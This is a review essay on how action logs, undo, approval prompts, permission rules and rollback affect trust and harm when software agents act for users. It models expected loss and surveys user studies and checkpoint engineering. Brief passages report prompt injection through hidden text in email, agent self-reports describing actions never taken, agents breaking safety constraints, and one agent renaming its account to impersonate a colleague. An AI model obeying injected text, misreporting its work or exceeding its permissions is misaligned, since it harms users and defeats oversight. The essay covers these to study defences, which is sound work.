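# Action logs, undo and status indicators for software agents: what they do for trust and for risk

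## What the controls are, and what trust means here

A delegated agent is software that carries out a task for a person by taking actions in other programs, such as sending messages, editing files, buying things or changing database records. Most such agents today consist of a language model, which picks the next action, and a surrounding program, which runs it. A chatbot's error usually stays on the page as text, but Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that the same error in live software can delete a file, leak a secret or transfer money that nobody intended to send. Companies that sell agents therefore add controls, chiefly action logs, undo, status indicators, approval prompts and permission rules. Some of these limit the damage an agent can do, while others mostly make people more comfortable about handing work over, and it can be hard to tell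 from the outside which kind a control is.

### An agent in a mailbox

Suppose someone with several thousand unread messages tells an agent to clear out the mailbox by throwing away newsletters, archiving old threads and answering simple meeting requests. Commercial products already come close to this. Android Authority (2025) reported that Google had announced a Gmail feature that deletes or archives unwanted mail. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* describes a tool from Anthropic that can archive and trash messages, and can send them without approval if the user allows it. The danger is real, as the agent OpenClaw has caused an incident in a mailbox.

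The agent works in a loop. It reads part of the mailbox, the model picks an action, the surrounding program runs it, and the result becomes input for the next step. Chen and colleagues write this as a policy π(a | h, o, g, c), where the action a depends on what the agent has kept from earlier steps (h), what it can observe now (o), the user's goal (g) and the user's constraints (c). The observation is always partial. For example, a sender's address doesn't show that this month's bulletin from the housing association contains the date of a hearing.

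Two controls apply before the agent acts. An approval prompt, such as "Send this reply to Dana?", holds up one action until the user allows or refuses it. A standing rule applies in advance to a whole class of actions. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, defines three types of rule. An allow rule lets a tool run without a prompt, an ask rule brings up a prompt every time, and a deny rule blocks the tool. The program checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match, so an allow rule cannot override a deny rule. For the mailbox, a cautious user might allow archiving, require a prompt before sending, and deny permanent deletion. But these rules match a tool's name or a pattern in a command, so they cannot single out newsletters as a category. Unless someone lists the senders, the user has to choose between one rule for all deletions and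 a prompt for every message.

Products differ in how much a single approval covers. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, Spark requests confirmation before every task that involves web browsing. Yocco's *Designing For Agentic AI*, a February 2026 guide for interface designers, recommends a preview of the whole plan, with buttons to proceed, edit it or take over. It also recommends an "autonomy dial" with four settings, from only making suggestions to acting alone. A user of an email assistant could set the dial separately for scheduling meetings and for sending mail. When one approval covers more actions, users are interrupted less often but know less about each action they have agreed to.

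A status indicator shows what the agent is doing now, or whether a step or the whole task succeeded or failed. Examples are "Archiving 212 of 1,840" and a green tick. Many interfaces also show a trace of the agent's steps, often a mix of logged actions, summaries and screenshots. A stop button halts the run, but it can't recall messages already sent, and it helps only if someone is watching. Google warns in *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* that a user who is offline when a scheduled action runs may not be able to stop it.

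Afterwards, the user can check the action log, a record of the actions taken, which the surrounding software writes. The agent's self-report is the model's own account of the work, usually a closing message such as "I archived 1,840 newsletters and answered three invitations". The model generates this message like any other text, so it can omit an action or describe one that never took place, whereas a log entry exists because the software ran something. But a log entry that correctly records the archiving of 1,840 messages does not show that one of them was the bulletin with the hearing date.

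Undo means any way of reversing an action after the agent has taken it. For example, the user can move messages back from the trash. A system can also save a checkpoint, an earlier state of the files or the session, and return to it later, which engineers call rollback. The reply to Dana is harder to undo because it is now in another person's mailbox. Restoring the user's own mail to a checkpoint cannot remove this external effect, so all that remains is a compensating action, such as sending a correction. Some actions can be reversed only for a limited time, and for these Yocco recommends showing the deadline ("Undo available for 15 minutes"). The Claude tool that Engadget describes cannot permanently delete mail, which keeps recovery possible even if the user does not notice a mistake right away. Engineering tests are needed to determine which actions software can reverse fully, partly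 or not at all.

### What software enforces and what a model is told

A user might also type "never delete anything from my accountant" into the agent's instructions. Unlike a deny rule, this instruction makes deletion less likely but doesn't block it, because it is only part of the text the model takes as input, alongside the task and the mail itself. One risk Engadget lists is that a hidden prompt in an incoming message hijacks the agent. Such a prompt reaches the model as text, just as the user's instruction does.

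An enforced control is applied by software outside the agent, so it holds whatever the model produces. Anthropic says its permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", while written instructions only shape what the model attempts. Chen and colleagues note that the action a model selects is not identical to the permission the system finally exercises. An enforced control applies after the model selects the action and before the system exercises the permission.

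Enforcement comes in layers. A later version of Anthropic's documentation explains that a deny rule for a whole tool removes the tool from the model's context, while a deny rule for a pattern, such as the file-deleting command rm, leaves the tool available and blocks matching calls. The operating system may impose a further set of limits, called a sandbox. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, Claude Code evaluates permission rules before a tool runs, whereas the sandbox covers a command and every process it starts. If a harmless-looking command launches a script that deletes files, the permission rule has checked only the command. Lecture slides from UT Austin similarly separate the boundary (what the agent can touch) from the approval (when it must stop for a human), and leave the boundary to the operating system.

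Some controls restrict the agent but not its user. Vermont's guidance notes that users can widen what the sandbox lets the agent read, while only the administrator can lift a centrally managed deny rule. Approval prompts are the most important case. The software blocks the action until a person approves it, and the protection then depends entirely on whether that person reads the prompt.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

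In everyday speech, "trust" can mean an attitude, a behaviour or a property of the machine, and these need separate names. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on research into autopilots, plant controllers and similar machinery, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, so a person who delegates the mailbox, clicks "approve" or leaves the log unread is relying on the agent, however much trust they would report on a questionnaire. Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, which Lee and See define as its actual capability.

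Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define trust differently, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. Their 1995 definition was the most widely accepted one when Lee and See wrote. Lee and See define trust as an attitude because many things can intervene between an attitude and an act. They borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances permit. Workload or a shortage of time can break the chain. Self-confidence also matters, because operators who trust themselves more than the machine tend to take manual control, while those who doubt their own skill tend to leave things to the machine. A user who distrusts the mail agent may still approve its fortieth request because a meeting starts in two minutes. Counting that approval as a sign of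 trust would be a mistake, and a questionnaire about trust would not reveal that the user had approved the request.

Trust is calibrated when it matches capability. Lee and See plot trust against trustworthiness, with calibrated trust on the diagonal. Overtrust lies above the line and leads to misuse, as when the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust lies below the line and leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their potential benefits. A single overall level of trust is too crude. Lee and See also look at resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the whole system. A mail agent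 may sort newsletters almost without fail but do badly at picking out old threads that still matter, so a user who trusts it equally for both tasks will be wrong about at least one.

The value of a control that raises trust therefore depends on how reliable the agent is and how much the user already trusts it. If the agent hardly ever errs and the user rechecks every archived message by hand, a clear log that raises trust can save hours of checking and let very few errors through. If the agent discards one important message in fifty, the same log, with the same effect on trust, removes the checking that would have caught the loss. The log could still help if the user found the lost message in it, but that is a separate effect and needs separate evidence. Lee and See's advice to designers is accordingly "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

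An interface's appearance alone can affect how much people trust it. Lee and See cite work in which cool colours and a balanced layout led people to trust an interface, and a survey of over 1,400 people in which the credibility of websites depended heavily on details such as a physical address and photographs of the organisation. More realistic images also made people rely more on an aid for detecting targets. A neat timeline with green ticks may well increase trust in the same way, but these findings concern websites and displays from more than twenty years ago, and the effect may not be the same size for agents.

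In experiments that Lee and See review, people who had to monitor highly reliable automation while doing other tasks tended to miss its failures, and highly experienced pilots did no better. People whose only task was to monitor it caught almost all of them. Someone who delegates a mailbox is like the people with other tasks, because they delegate so that they can do something else. Ten minutes of monitoring by hand in the middle of a simulated flight substantially improved the detection of later failures.

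Product design advice still often aims to increase trust. Yocco recommends a log with an undo button because it "dramatically lowers the perceived risk of granting autonomy", and proposes measuring its success by the share of users who switch to fully autonomous operation within seven days of using undo. That share could rise whether or not the agent deserved that autonomy. Yocco also recommends switching off automation for any task in which users reverse more than 5% of the actions, which ties autonomy to the errors that users notice. A reassurance-only control is one that raises trust or the feeling of control without lowering expected harm.

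### From usability rules to the debate of 1997

Undo and status displays are much older than language models. *Improving a human-computer dialogue* (Molich and Nielsen, 1990) used nine principles to classify the design problems in a simple telephone directory program, and two of these principles recur in modern discussions of agents. "Provide feedback" requires a system to keep its user informed about what is going on. "Provide clearly marked exits" requires an emergency exit from any state the user has entered by mistake. The 1990 wording does not mention undo, which came with Nielsen's 1994 list of ten heuristics. *The 10 Usability Heuristics Reimagined* (Nielsen, 2023) describes that list as a refinement of the earlier one. The version in the University of British Columbia's *List of Heuristics* adds "Support undo and redo" to the rule about exits.

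The old principles addressed mistakes made by the user, who chose the wrong function, ended up in an unwanted state and backed out. Cohoon (2026), a researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, applies them to agents, treating the stop button and version control as exits and a display of proposed code changes as error prevention. This is reasonable, but when an agent makes a mistake, the user has not performed the action and may never have seen it, so undo helps only once somebody discovers the mistake. Exits have also long been meant to reassure users. The University of Calgary's 1997 course notes, *Clearly Marked Exits*, justify them by the user's "feeling of being in control" as well as by the certainty that people will make errors.

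In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) publicly debated whether people should hand tasks to software at all. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which the user points at visible objects, every action is quick and reversible, and the result appears at once. He argued that people who can see and predict what a program does can take responsibility for the outcome, and that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents undermines that responsibility. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory answered that delegation was unavoidable because networks changed without the user's doing anything, new users had little training, and the number of tasks kept growing. She said she would leave car repairs to a mechanic even if she had a perfect interface for doing them herself. Her group's Kasbah system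 sold second-hand goods on its users' behalf. The owner of a CD could set an asking price of $12, a minimum of $9 and a deadline of two months, which in present terms is a standing rule.

Shneiderman and Maes agreed on more than the title suggests. Maes regarded agents as a complement to direct manipulation and insisted that users "must never feel out of control". Her phrase could mean that users need control or only that they need to feel in control, and that ambiguity is the main difficulty with today's controls. When a questioner brought up cockpits and medical systems, Maes replied that she had deliberately chosen applications where an error would do little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page. That was a sound answer at the time, but it does not cover an agent that sends mail in its user's name. Shneiderman wanted the builders of agents to show people what was happening so that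 they could supervise it. He later illustrated the point with the autofocus camera that Alan Wexelblat had used to photograph the debate. It had focused on the poster behind the speakers, and Shneiderman discovered that almost all the slides were unusable only when he went through them.

He mainly asked for studies of real users doing real tasks, measuring performance first and satisfaction second. For controls on delegated agents, this means finding out which controls lower harm and which only reassure. Theory can identify the conditions under which a control reduces expected harm. Engineering tests check what rollback restores, and analyses of session records compare self-reports with the actions behind them. Controlled experiments, some with seeded errors (mistakes planted on purpose), measure what people catch. Incident reports and observation of everyday use cover conditions where users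 are busy and permissions are live.

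## Theory: when a control lowers expected harm, and how to measure it

Suppose an agent takes a wrong action that costs H if nobody corrects it. A control such as undo reduces that cost only if the user notices the error in time, does something about it, and thereby repairs at least part of the damage. Let d be the chance that the user notices in time, a the chance that a user who has noticed then acts, and r the share of the harm that acting restores. The expected loss per wrong action is

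H(1 − d·a·r)

Because the factors multiply, the share of harm averted cannot exceed the smallest of them. For example, an undo button might restore everything, and a user might always press it after finding a mistake. If that user finds only one mistake in twenty before it is too late, the button averts 5% of the harm.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions a month, 1% of them are wrong, and each wrong action costs $200 if it isn't reversed. Without controls, the user loses $2,000 a month. An undo button with d = 0.2, a = 0.9 and r = 0.9 prevents 16.2% of that loss (the product of the three), reducing it to $1,676. Making restoration perfect (r = 1) would reduce the loss only to $1,640, while doubling the chance of noticing (d = 0.4) would reduce it to $1,352.

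Action logs and status indicators can raise d but restore nothing, while undo provides r without changing d. Logs and undo are therefore worth more together than apart. If the doubling of d in the example comes from a log, the log alone saves nothing, undo alone saves $324, and the two together save $648. An approval prompt comes before the action, so a refusal prevents all of the harm, but the user has to recognise the error in the prompt and refuse. A deny rule doesn't depend on the user noticing an error, because it blocks a class of wrong actions and so reduces their number.

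The type of action limits r. Zhai, Li and Wang (*Revisable by Design*, 2026) separate actions that software can reverse exactly from those it can only compensate for, and point out that no planning algorithm can avoid the cost of compensation once the agent has acted. Sending a correction after a mistaken email therefore leaves r below 1.

The other two factors depend on people and can change with use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention, and that long use of automation also erodes the skills needed to recognise a mistake. If so, a value of d measured in someone's first week with an agent will be too high for the sixth month. As for a, *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) observes that current systems write detailed logs for investigators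 to read months later, and that these are of little use to someone who has to decide now. It proposes a short summary of which actions are completed, undone, pending or irreversible.

The formula leaves out the cost of the user's time. If users doubled d by spending ten seconds checking each of the 1,000 actions, at $30 an hour, the checking would cost about $83 and save $324. At a minute per action, it would cost $500, which is more than it would save.

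### When a safety feature leads to more risk

Having an undo button may also change how people behave. If it leads the user to delegate 30% more actions of the same kind, the agent makes 13 errors a month instead of 10, and the loss rises to about $2,179, which is more than the user lost without undo. The break-even increase in delegation is 1/(1 − d·a·r) − 1, or about 19%. With d = 0.8, it would be 184%. It therefore takes much less extra delegation to cancel out the benefit of a weak control than that of a strong one.

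A control can still be worthwhile if total loss rises, because the user delegates more in order to get more done. Each extra action carries an expected loss of about $1.68, so the extra delegation is worthwhile if an action is worth more than that to the user. But people probably delegate the safest tasks first, so the extra actions may be riskier. If 2% of them go wrong, the expected loss on each doubles to $3.35. Users may also respond to the control by checking less. If d falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the loss on the original 1,000 actions rises to $1,838, and the only benefit is the time saved on checking.

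Injury prevention researchers call this kind of response risk compensation. In a lecture to the Fifth World Conference on Injury Prevention and Control, Hedlund described it as the hypothesis that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. The strongest version, that they use up all of it, is poorly supported. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that American vehicle safety standards had brought no overall gain, but according to *Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of the concept in HIV prevention, later work proved his results wrong.

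Weaker versions of risk compensation have mixed support. The literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one study in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet on. It also cites a meta-analysis in which helmets reduced injuries, with little evidence of negative effects. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn but risk compensation is at best partial*, whose title sums up its result, distinguishes compensation from risk homeostasis, the theory that people have a preferred level of perceived risk and adjust their behaviour to get back to it. A user could take somewhat more risk because an undo button is available without having a preferred level of risk to return to.

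More troubling, a safety feature may lead people to take risks it does not protect against. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) gave participants either a helmet or a baseball cap and presented it as a mount for an eye tracker. Those with the helmet scored higher on laboratory measures of risk-taking, although the tasks posed no danger that a helmet could reduce. If software has a similar effect, a visible undo button might make users bolder about sending email, which undo cannot recall. Bhatia and Neuman expect a similar effect, but laboratory scores are limited evidence of how people would behave over a month of delegating their email.

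Some evidence points the other way. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) report three experiments in which automation reduced risk-taking, apparently because people felt less in control of the outcome. But when the automation was more reliable, people felt more in control and took more risks. An undo button that makes users feel in control might therefore lead them to take more risks, even if the automation itself makes them more cautious. These studies do not settle how much more people will delegate to a software agent. It seems most reasonable to expect partial compensation, which in the worked example would mean that delegation rises by less than 19%. That margin is narrow, so a fairly small underestimate of the rise could turn an expected reduction in harm into an increase.

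### Acting, asking and holding back

So far the user has decided how much to delegate. Developers also decide when an agent should go ahead by itself and when it should ask. Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), a response to the debate between advocates of agents and of direct manipulation, derived a rule for this from expected utility. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the user has a certain goal G. The system can act (A) or not act (¬A), and each of the four combinations has a utility u. The expected utilities are

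acting: p·u(A,G) + (1 − p)·u(A,¬G)

not acting: p·u(¬A,G) + (1 − p)·u(¬A,¬G)

An agent should act when the expected gain, pB, exceeds the expected loss, (1 − p)C, where p is the probability that the user wants the action, B is what the user gains from a wanted action, and C is what the user loses from an unwanted one. This is true when p is above the threshold p* = C/(B + C). If a wanted reply saves the user $2 and an unwanted one costs $200, the agent should send it only when it is more than 99% likely that the user wants it.

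Asking is a third option. A question usually does less damage than an unwanted action, but it is a little worse than doing what the user wanted without asking. There are therefore two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. The agent should do nothing below the lower one, ask between them, and act above the upper one. Suppose a question takes 20 cents' worth of the user's attention and the user always answers correctly. With the figures above, the agent should do nothing below 10%, ask between 10% and 99.9%, and act without asking above 99.9%.

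Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, a program that read each email its user opened and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule something. Two thresholds on that estimate determined whether it did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The threshold for action could rise when the user was concentrating on something else, because an unwanted interruption would do more harm, and fall when the user was in a hurry, because a failure to help would do more harm. Users could also set both thresholds themselves. LookOut left the appointment on the screen for the user to edit and save, so a mistake did little harm.

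Undo lowers the expected cost of an unwanted action, so under Horvitz's rule the agent should ask less often. That is reasonable if the developer has the right value for d·a·r. In the worked example, an unwanted reply still costs $167.60 on average with the undo button, so the agent should act without asking only when the probability that the user wants the reply is above 99.88%. A developer who assumes that users notice and reverse every error, and that undo restores 90% of the harm, will put the cost at $20 and the threshold at 99%. At a probability of 99%, the true expected loss from acting is $1.68, while asking costs 20 cents.

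Bhatia and Neuman suspect that developers will make this kind of mistake because users dislike interruptions, and easy recovery tempts developers to interrupt them less. The developer benefits from the smoother product while others bear the harm from its errors, which economists call moral hazard. Bhatia and Neuman present this as a hypothesis and have not measured it. As a remedy, they propose that every recovery leave a permanent mark on the agent's record, much as aviation safety programmes record near misses. This is sensible, but the record would contain only the errors that a person or program had detected.

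Bhatia and Neuman also question the probability p. They argue that nobody can properly calibrate an estimate of what a user intended, because the intention is never observable and feedback shows only what the user was prepared to tolerate. This seems too strong for simple tasks. A user who moves a message back from the trash shows fairly clearly that they didn't want it deleted. But a user who does nothing may be satisfied or may never have looked, so a developer who counts every such case as a success will overestimate p.

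Careless approval also undermines the rule. If the user clicks "yes" without reading, asking about an unwanted action has the same result as taking it, plus an interruption. The agent should then hold back more often than the thresholds suggest.

### How often should users check?

Horvitz's rule covers one decision at a time, whereas an agent may take sixteen steps in a row, each building on the last. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) ask where to place checks in such a sequence to minimise the user's time. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. The participants typically looked at the final result. If something was wrong, they went through the history from the beginning, told the agent how to fix the first bad step, and waited while it redid the rest.

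The model puts a time on each of these stages. Let T[i, j] be the expected remaining time if the user has verified everything up to step i and next checks at step j. Then

T[i, j] = confirm(j) + P(i, j)·V(j) + Σ F(m)·[diagnose(i+1 … m) + correct(m) + redo(m … j) + V(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over m from i + 1 to j. P(i, j) is the probability that the agent gets every step after i right up to j, which is the product of the success rates of those steps. F(m) is the probability that the first error comes at step m. V(j) is the smallest expected time from step j onwards, given the best choice of later checks. The first term is the time for the check itself, the second covers the case where all is well, and the sum covers every place where the first error could be. There is always a check at the end, so a program can start there and work backwards to find the best schedule.

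Each check takes time even when the agent is right, but fewer checks leave more work to inspect and redo when it is wrong. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step if the agent gets 70% or fewer of the steps right, and a single check at the end if it gets 99% right.

Zhou and colleagues assume that results are clearly right or wrong, that users don't know the task well enough to skip steps when they look for an error, that errors carry over into later steps, and that once the user has verified a step, all earlier steps count as correct. Their equation also implies that a user who checks always recognises an error, so d is 1 at every check. This is optimistic, since participants in their own preliminary study failed to identify an existing error in 5 of the 40 trials. A missed error does extra damage under the fourth assumption, because the next search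 starts after it.

They then tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with checks along the way and once with a single check at the end. Both versions contained an error at the same place, modelled on a real agent failure, and a seventh run without errors kept people from expecting one every time. The checks along the way reduced average time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or by 13.54%. They reduced it by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. All the compared runs contained an error. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain none, and in those runs the extra checks would only add time.

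Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks, and 83% agreed that these helped prevent harmful errors. But the simulated agent could not do any real harm, so the 83% measures an impression. The timing results are more solid, though they concern efficiency. The model gives every step a finite redo time, which in effect assumes that the agent can redo everything. If each of 16 steps has a 99% chance of being correct, about 15% of runs contain at least one error, and a single check at the end comes too late if step three sent an email to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues recognise this limitation. They suggest counting money and other harms as well as the time needed to redo a step, and studying mandatory checks before high-stakes actions.

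### Measuring a control's effect

The three factors in the loss formula can be measured. If an agent errs once in a hundred actions, researchers who wait for natural errors will collect data very slowly, and they may never learn of the errors that everybody missed. Seeding errors deliberately solves both problems, because the researchers know where each error is and how much loss it would cause. *OSGuard* (2026) applies a similar technique to agents running without users. It added hazards to computer tasks that an agent could already complete, while keeping the tasks solvable. In 37.8% of runs, the agent reached the goal but broke at least one safety constraint. A guardrail (software that screens the agent's actions) helped only slightly. A test that recorded only whether the agent had finished would have counted those runs as successes.

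Researchers can test a control by randomly assigning users to versions of the same agent with and without it, and planting the same errors in both. They record whether each person notices the error before the deadline for repairing it, whether the person then acts, and how far the final state of the files, accounts and messages differs from what it should have been. These observations give separate estimates of d, a and r, and show which one most limits the control's benefit. Researchers should also include correct actions that look suspicious, because a control can cause harm by leading people to undo good work. If each person meets one error, they need about 80 people in each group to distinguish a d of 0.2 from a d of 0.4 with the usual 80% power.

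Errors in the test must not be too frequent, because a participant who finds a mistake every few minutes will be more alert than someone whose agent has worked well for weeks. A test with fixed tasks also cannot show whether the control leads people to delegate more, so a second test has to let participants choose which tasks to hand over to the agent.

Researchers should measure trust separately, preferably with one reliable agent and one unreliable agent, to see whether the control raises trust in both alike. They should also record checking directly, such as by logging whether users opened the action log, because people's reports of their own checking can conflict. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a tool that displays warnings about risks in a chatbot's answers. Participants reported less checking while the warnings were active. When asked afterwards about using chatbots without the tool,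 26 said they now checked more than before the study, 17 about the same and 2 less. The warnings may have replaced some checking at first and encouraged it later, or participants may have remembered being more careful than they were.

Together the results place a control in one of four cells. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| | Trust rises | Trust does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm falls** | Protective and reassuring: a log that leads users to errors they can still undo | Quietly protective: a deny rule that users never see in operation |
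| **Harm does not fall** | Reassurance-only: a green tick that appears whether or not the task succeeded | Ineffective: a prompt that annoys users, who approve it unread |

The rows refer to harm on a fixed set of tasks. The harms and benefits of any extra delegation have to be counted separately. A control can move to a different cell when the agent, the task or the users change. A small study that finds no significant drop in harm does not show that a control is reassurance-only. To show that, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a reduction would matter and then recruit enough people to detect it.

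### Where the averages mislead

The $200 in the worked example is an average, and very different losses can produce it. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 wrong actions cost $100 and the remaining one costs $100,100. The average is still $200. If undo works as before on the ordinary errors but cannot reverse the large one, it averts about 8% of the expected loss instead of 16%. At ten errors a month, the large loss occurs about once every eight years, so a trial of a few months would probably miss it and give the 16% figure. Severe losses are often irreversible, so H tends to be high where r is low. It is safer to calculate the loss for each class of action and add up the results. A user who could not survive a loss of $100,000 should block that class of action or insist on a check every time, whatever the average is.

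Responding to an error can also do damage. Bhatia and Neuman give the example of an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat and then starts sending the application documents. The letting agency's own agent demands a full bank history and biometric identification, a security monitor correctly stops the application, and the user loses the deposit. A person might have negotiated or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. In such a case r can be negative, because stopping does more harm than it prevents. Bhatia and Neuman therefore want the system to let the user choose before it aborts.

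Attackers break the model in a different way, because they choose which errors occur. Someone who hides an instruction in an email can aim for an action that users rarely notice and cannot reverse, such as forwarding a bank statement at night. The relevant figure is then the lowest value of d·a·r among the actions the attacker can trigger, rather than the average. Bhatia and Neuman cite work showing that attackers can also exploit rollback, because an agent restored to an earlier state may write a slightly different request when it tries again. A payment service, for instance, might accept the second request as a new payment.

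Errors also tend to come in groups. Mitchell and colleagues note that the consequences of one mistaken tool call can cascade through a plan with many steps. If ten errors are independent and the user notices each with probability 0.2, the chance of missing them all is 11%. If they all stem from one misunderstanding, and the user notices either all of them or none, that chance is 80%. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the bad months are much worse when the errors share a cause. A good log could make the grouping useful, because a user who finds one error could search the log for the others.

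Adding a second control may reduce errors less than its own catch rate suggests, because both controls can miss the same errors. Suppose an approval prompt and a later look at the log would each catch half of all errors. If they fail independently, a quarter of the errors get past both. But the same person reads both, and someone too busy to read the prompt may well be too busy to read the log. In the worst case, the second control catches nothing that the first one missed, and half of the errors still get through.

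## Engineering tests of undo: what rollback can and cannot restore

Engineers can study r, the share of the harm that undo reverses, without involving users. They let an agent work in a test environment, return the environment to an earlier state, and check what was restored. Software can now restore files and running programs within a few thousandths of a second, but this doesn't undo an email or a payment that has already left the machine.

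### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort an agent's actions into four classes, according to what it takes to reverse them. Applied to a mailbox, they look like this:

| Class | What reversal takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the world | Nothing | Searching for a message |
| Exactly reversible | An inverse action that restores the earlier state | Archiving a message |
| Compensable | A new action that makes the result acceptable | Sending a wrong reply, then a correction |
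| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or only at a prohibitive cost | Permanently deleting the only copy of a message |

Zhai and colleagues call the first class "idempotent", which normally describes an action that has the same effect whether it runs once or twice. Switching on an automatic reply is idempotent in that sense, but it belongs in the second class because it changes the mailbox.

An action's class can also change with circumstances. A message in the trash is recoverable until the mail service empties the folder, and a deletion is irreversible if it also destroys the backup. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that screens an agent's actions before they run, with a separate tier for actions that are reversible only while a stated condition holds. An exact inverse can score up to 1, an irreversible action scores 0, and partial compensation falls in between.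 A sequence gets the lowest score of any of its steps. *POLAR* gives external side effects a score of 0, while Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because a correction can follow. A correction may be enough for an email with the wrong meeting time but not for one that leaks a salary list, so the better description depends on the email.

Zhai and colleagues also define a task's reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of the available tools in the first two classes. They conclude that a run of n actions will on average contain at least (1 − ρ)n that software cannot exactly reverse. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with four tools, for reading, archiving, sending and permanent deletion, has a ratio of 0.5. If it archives 1,840 newsletters and sends three replies, the formula gives more than 900 actions that software cannot exactly reverse,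 but only the three replies qualify. To estimate r, developers would do better to count the actions an agent takes and weight them by the possible loss.

### The agent's memory and the outside world

Rolling back an agent can mean either removing the latest steps from its context, the text the model uses to choose its next action, or reversing what those steps did. Zhai and colleagues point out that the software can always cut the context, because it is only data, but whether it can reverse the effects depends on what the actions were.

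Rolling back an agent's memory without undoing its actions can make damage harder to find. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Cutting those steps from its context would leave the account renamed but remove the agent's record of renaming it.

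Memory is also harder to roll back once an agent keeps notes between sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, notes that deleting a stored fact can leave copies of it in summaries the agent made earlier.

### Checkpoint and restore

A checkpoint system pauses the agent between two actions, saves its state and lets it continue. To restore a checkpoint, it stops the agent, reloads the saved state and restarts the agent from there. This is difficult because the state has several parts that have to match. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *DeltaBox* that the programming agents SWE-agent and OpenHands reset a project's files with Git, a version control program, but leave running programs as they were. Those programs may still hold in memory the contents of files that no longer exist.

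DeltaBox is an isolated environment where an agent can run commands. It saves files and process memory together, copying only what has changed. In the runs that Dong and colleagues analysed, an average step altered about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the file data. To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the current layer and places an empty one on top, so that later edits go into the new layer and the old one stays intact. To restore the files, it switches back to the old layers. To save the memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process and can start a new process from that copy. It does all this while the agent waits for the model's next reply.

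On programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench, DeltaBox took 10.83 milliseconds to save a checkpoint and 1.86 to restore one, on average. Two existing environments, E2B and CubeSandbox, took 1,072 and 840 milliseconds to save a checkpoint, and 425 and 644 to restore one. Saving and restoring took up 39–51% of total running time with the older methods and 1–2% with DeltaBox. The main drawback is memory use, which grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints when the number of frozen copies was not limited. DeltaBox can therefore discard copies and use a slower restore that takes about 9 milliseconds.

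In these tests, a search program decided when to go back as it tried alternative repairs to the code, so the results are about speed, not about people correcting mistakes. Speed still matters to users, because a product can save a checkpoint before every action if each one takes almost no time. A user can then undo a bad step without losing the hour of good work before it, though any good work after that step is still lost.

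Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tested whether rollback helps agents finish their work. Their system saves the agent's context and the files in its working folder each time the model makes a decision. The agent can list these checkpoints, return to one, and take along a note on what went wrong. The main test had 82 engineering assignments, each with a hidden checklist of 5 to 12 requirements. After every failed submission, the agent learned the first requirement it had missed.

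With GPT-5.4, agents that could only carry on from where they were completed 62.2% of the tasks. Agents that started again from scratch, with notes on their earlier failures, completed 78.0%, and agents with AgentRewind completed 87.8%. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the respective rates were 33.7%, 43.1% and 51.2%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of 89 tasks, AgentRewind had a smaller advantage over carrying on, completing 83.1% compared with 78.7%.

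One task shows where the gain comes from. The agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. A wrong setting made the cataloguing tool overwrite those six with valid files. The agent without rollback later made new malformed files, but their contents did not match the originals. The agent that started from scratch recovered the originals each time but lost its finished repairs. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before it ran the tool, kept its repairs and chose the right setting.

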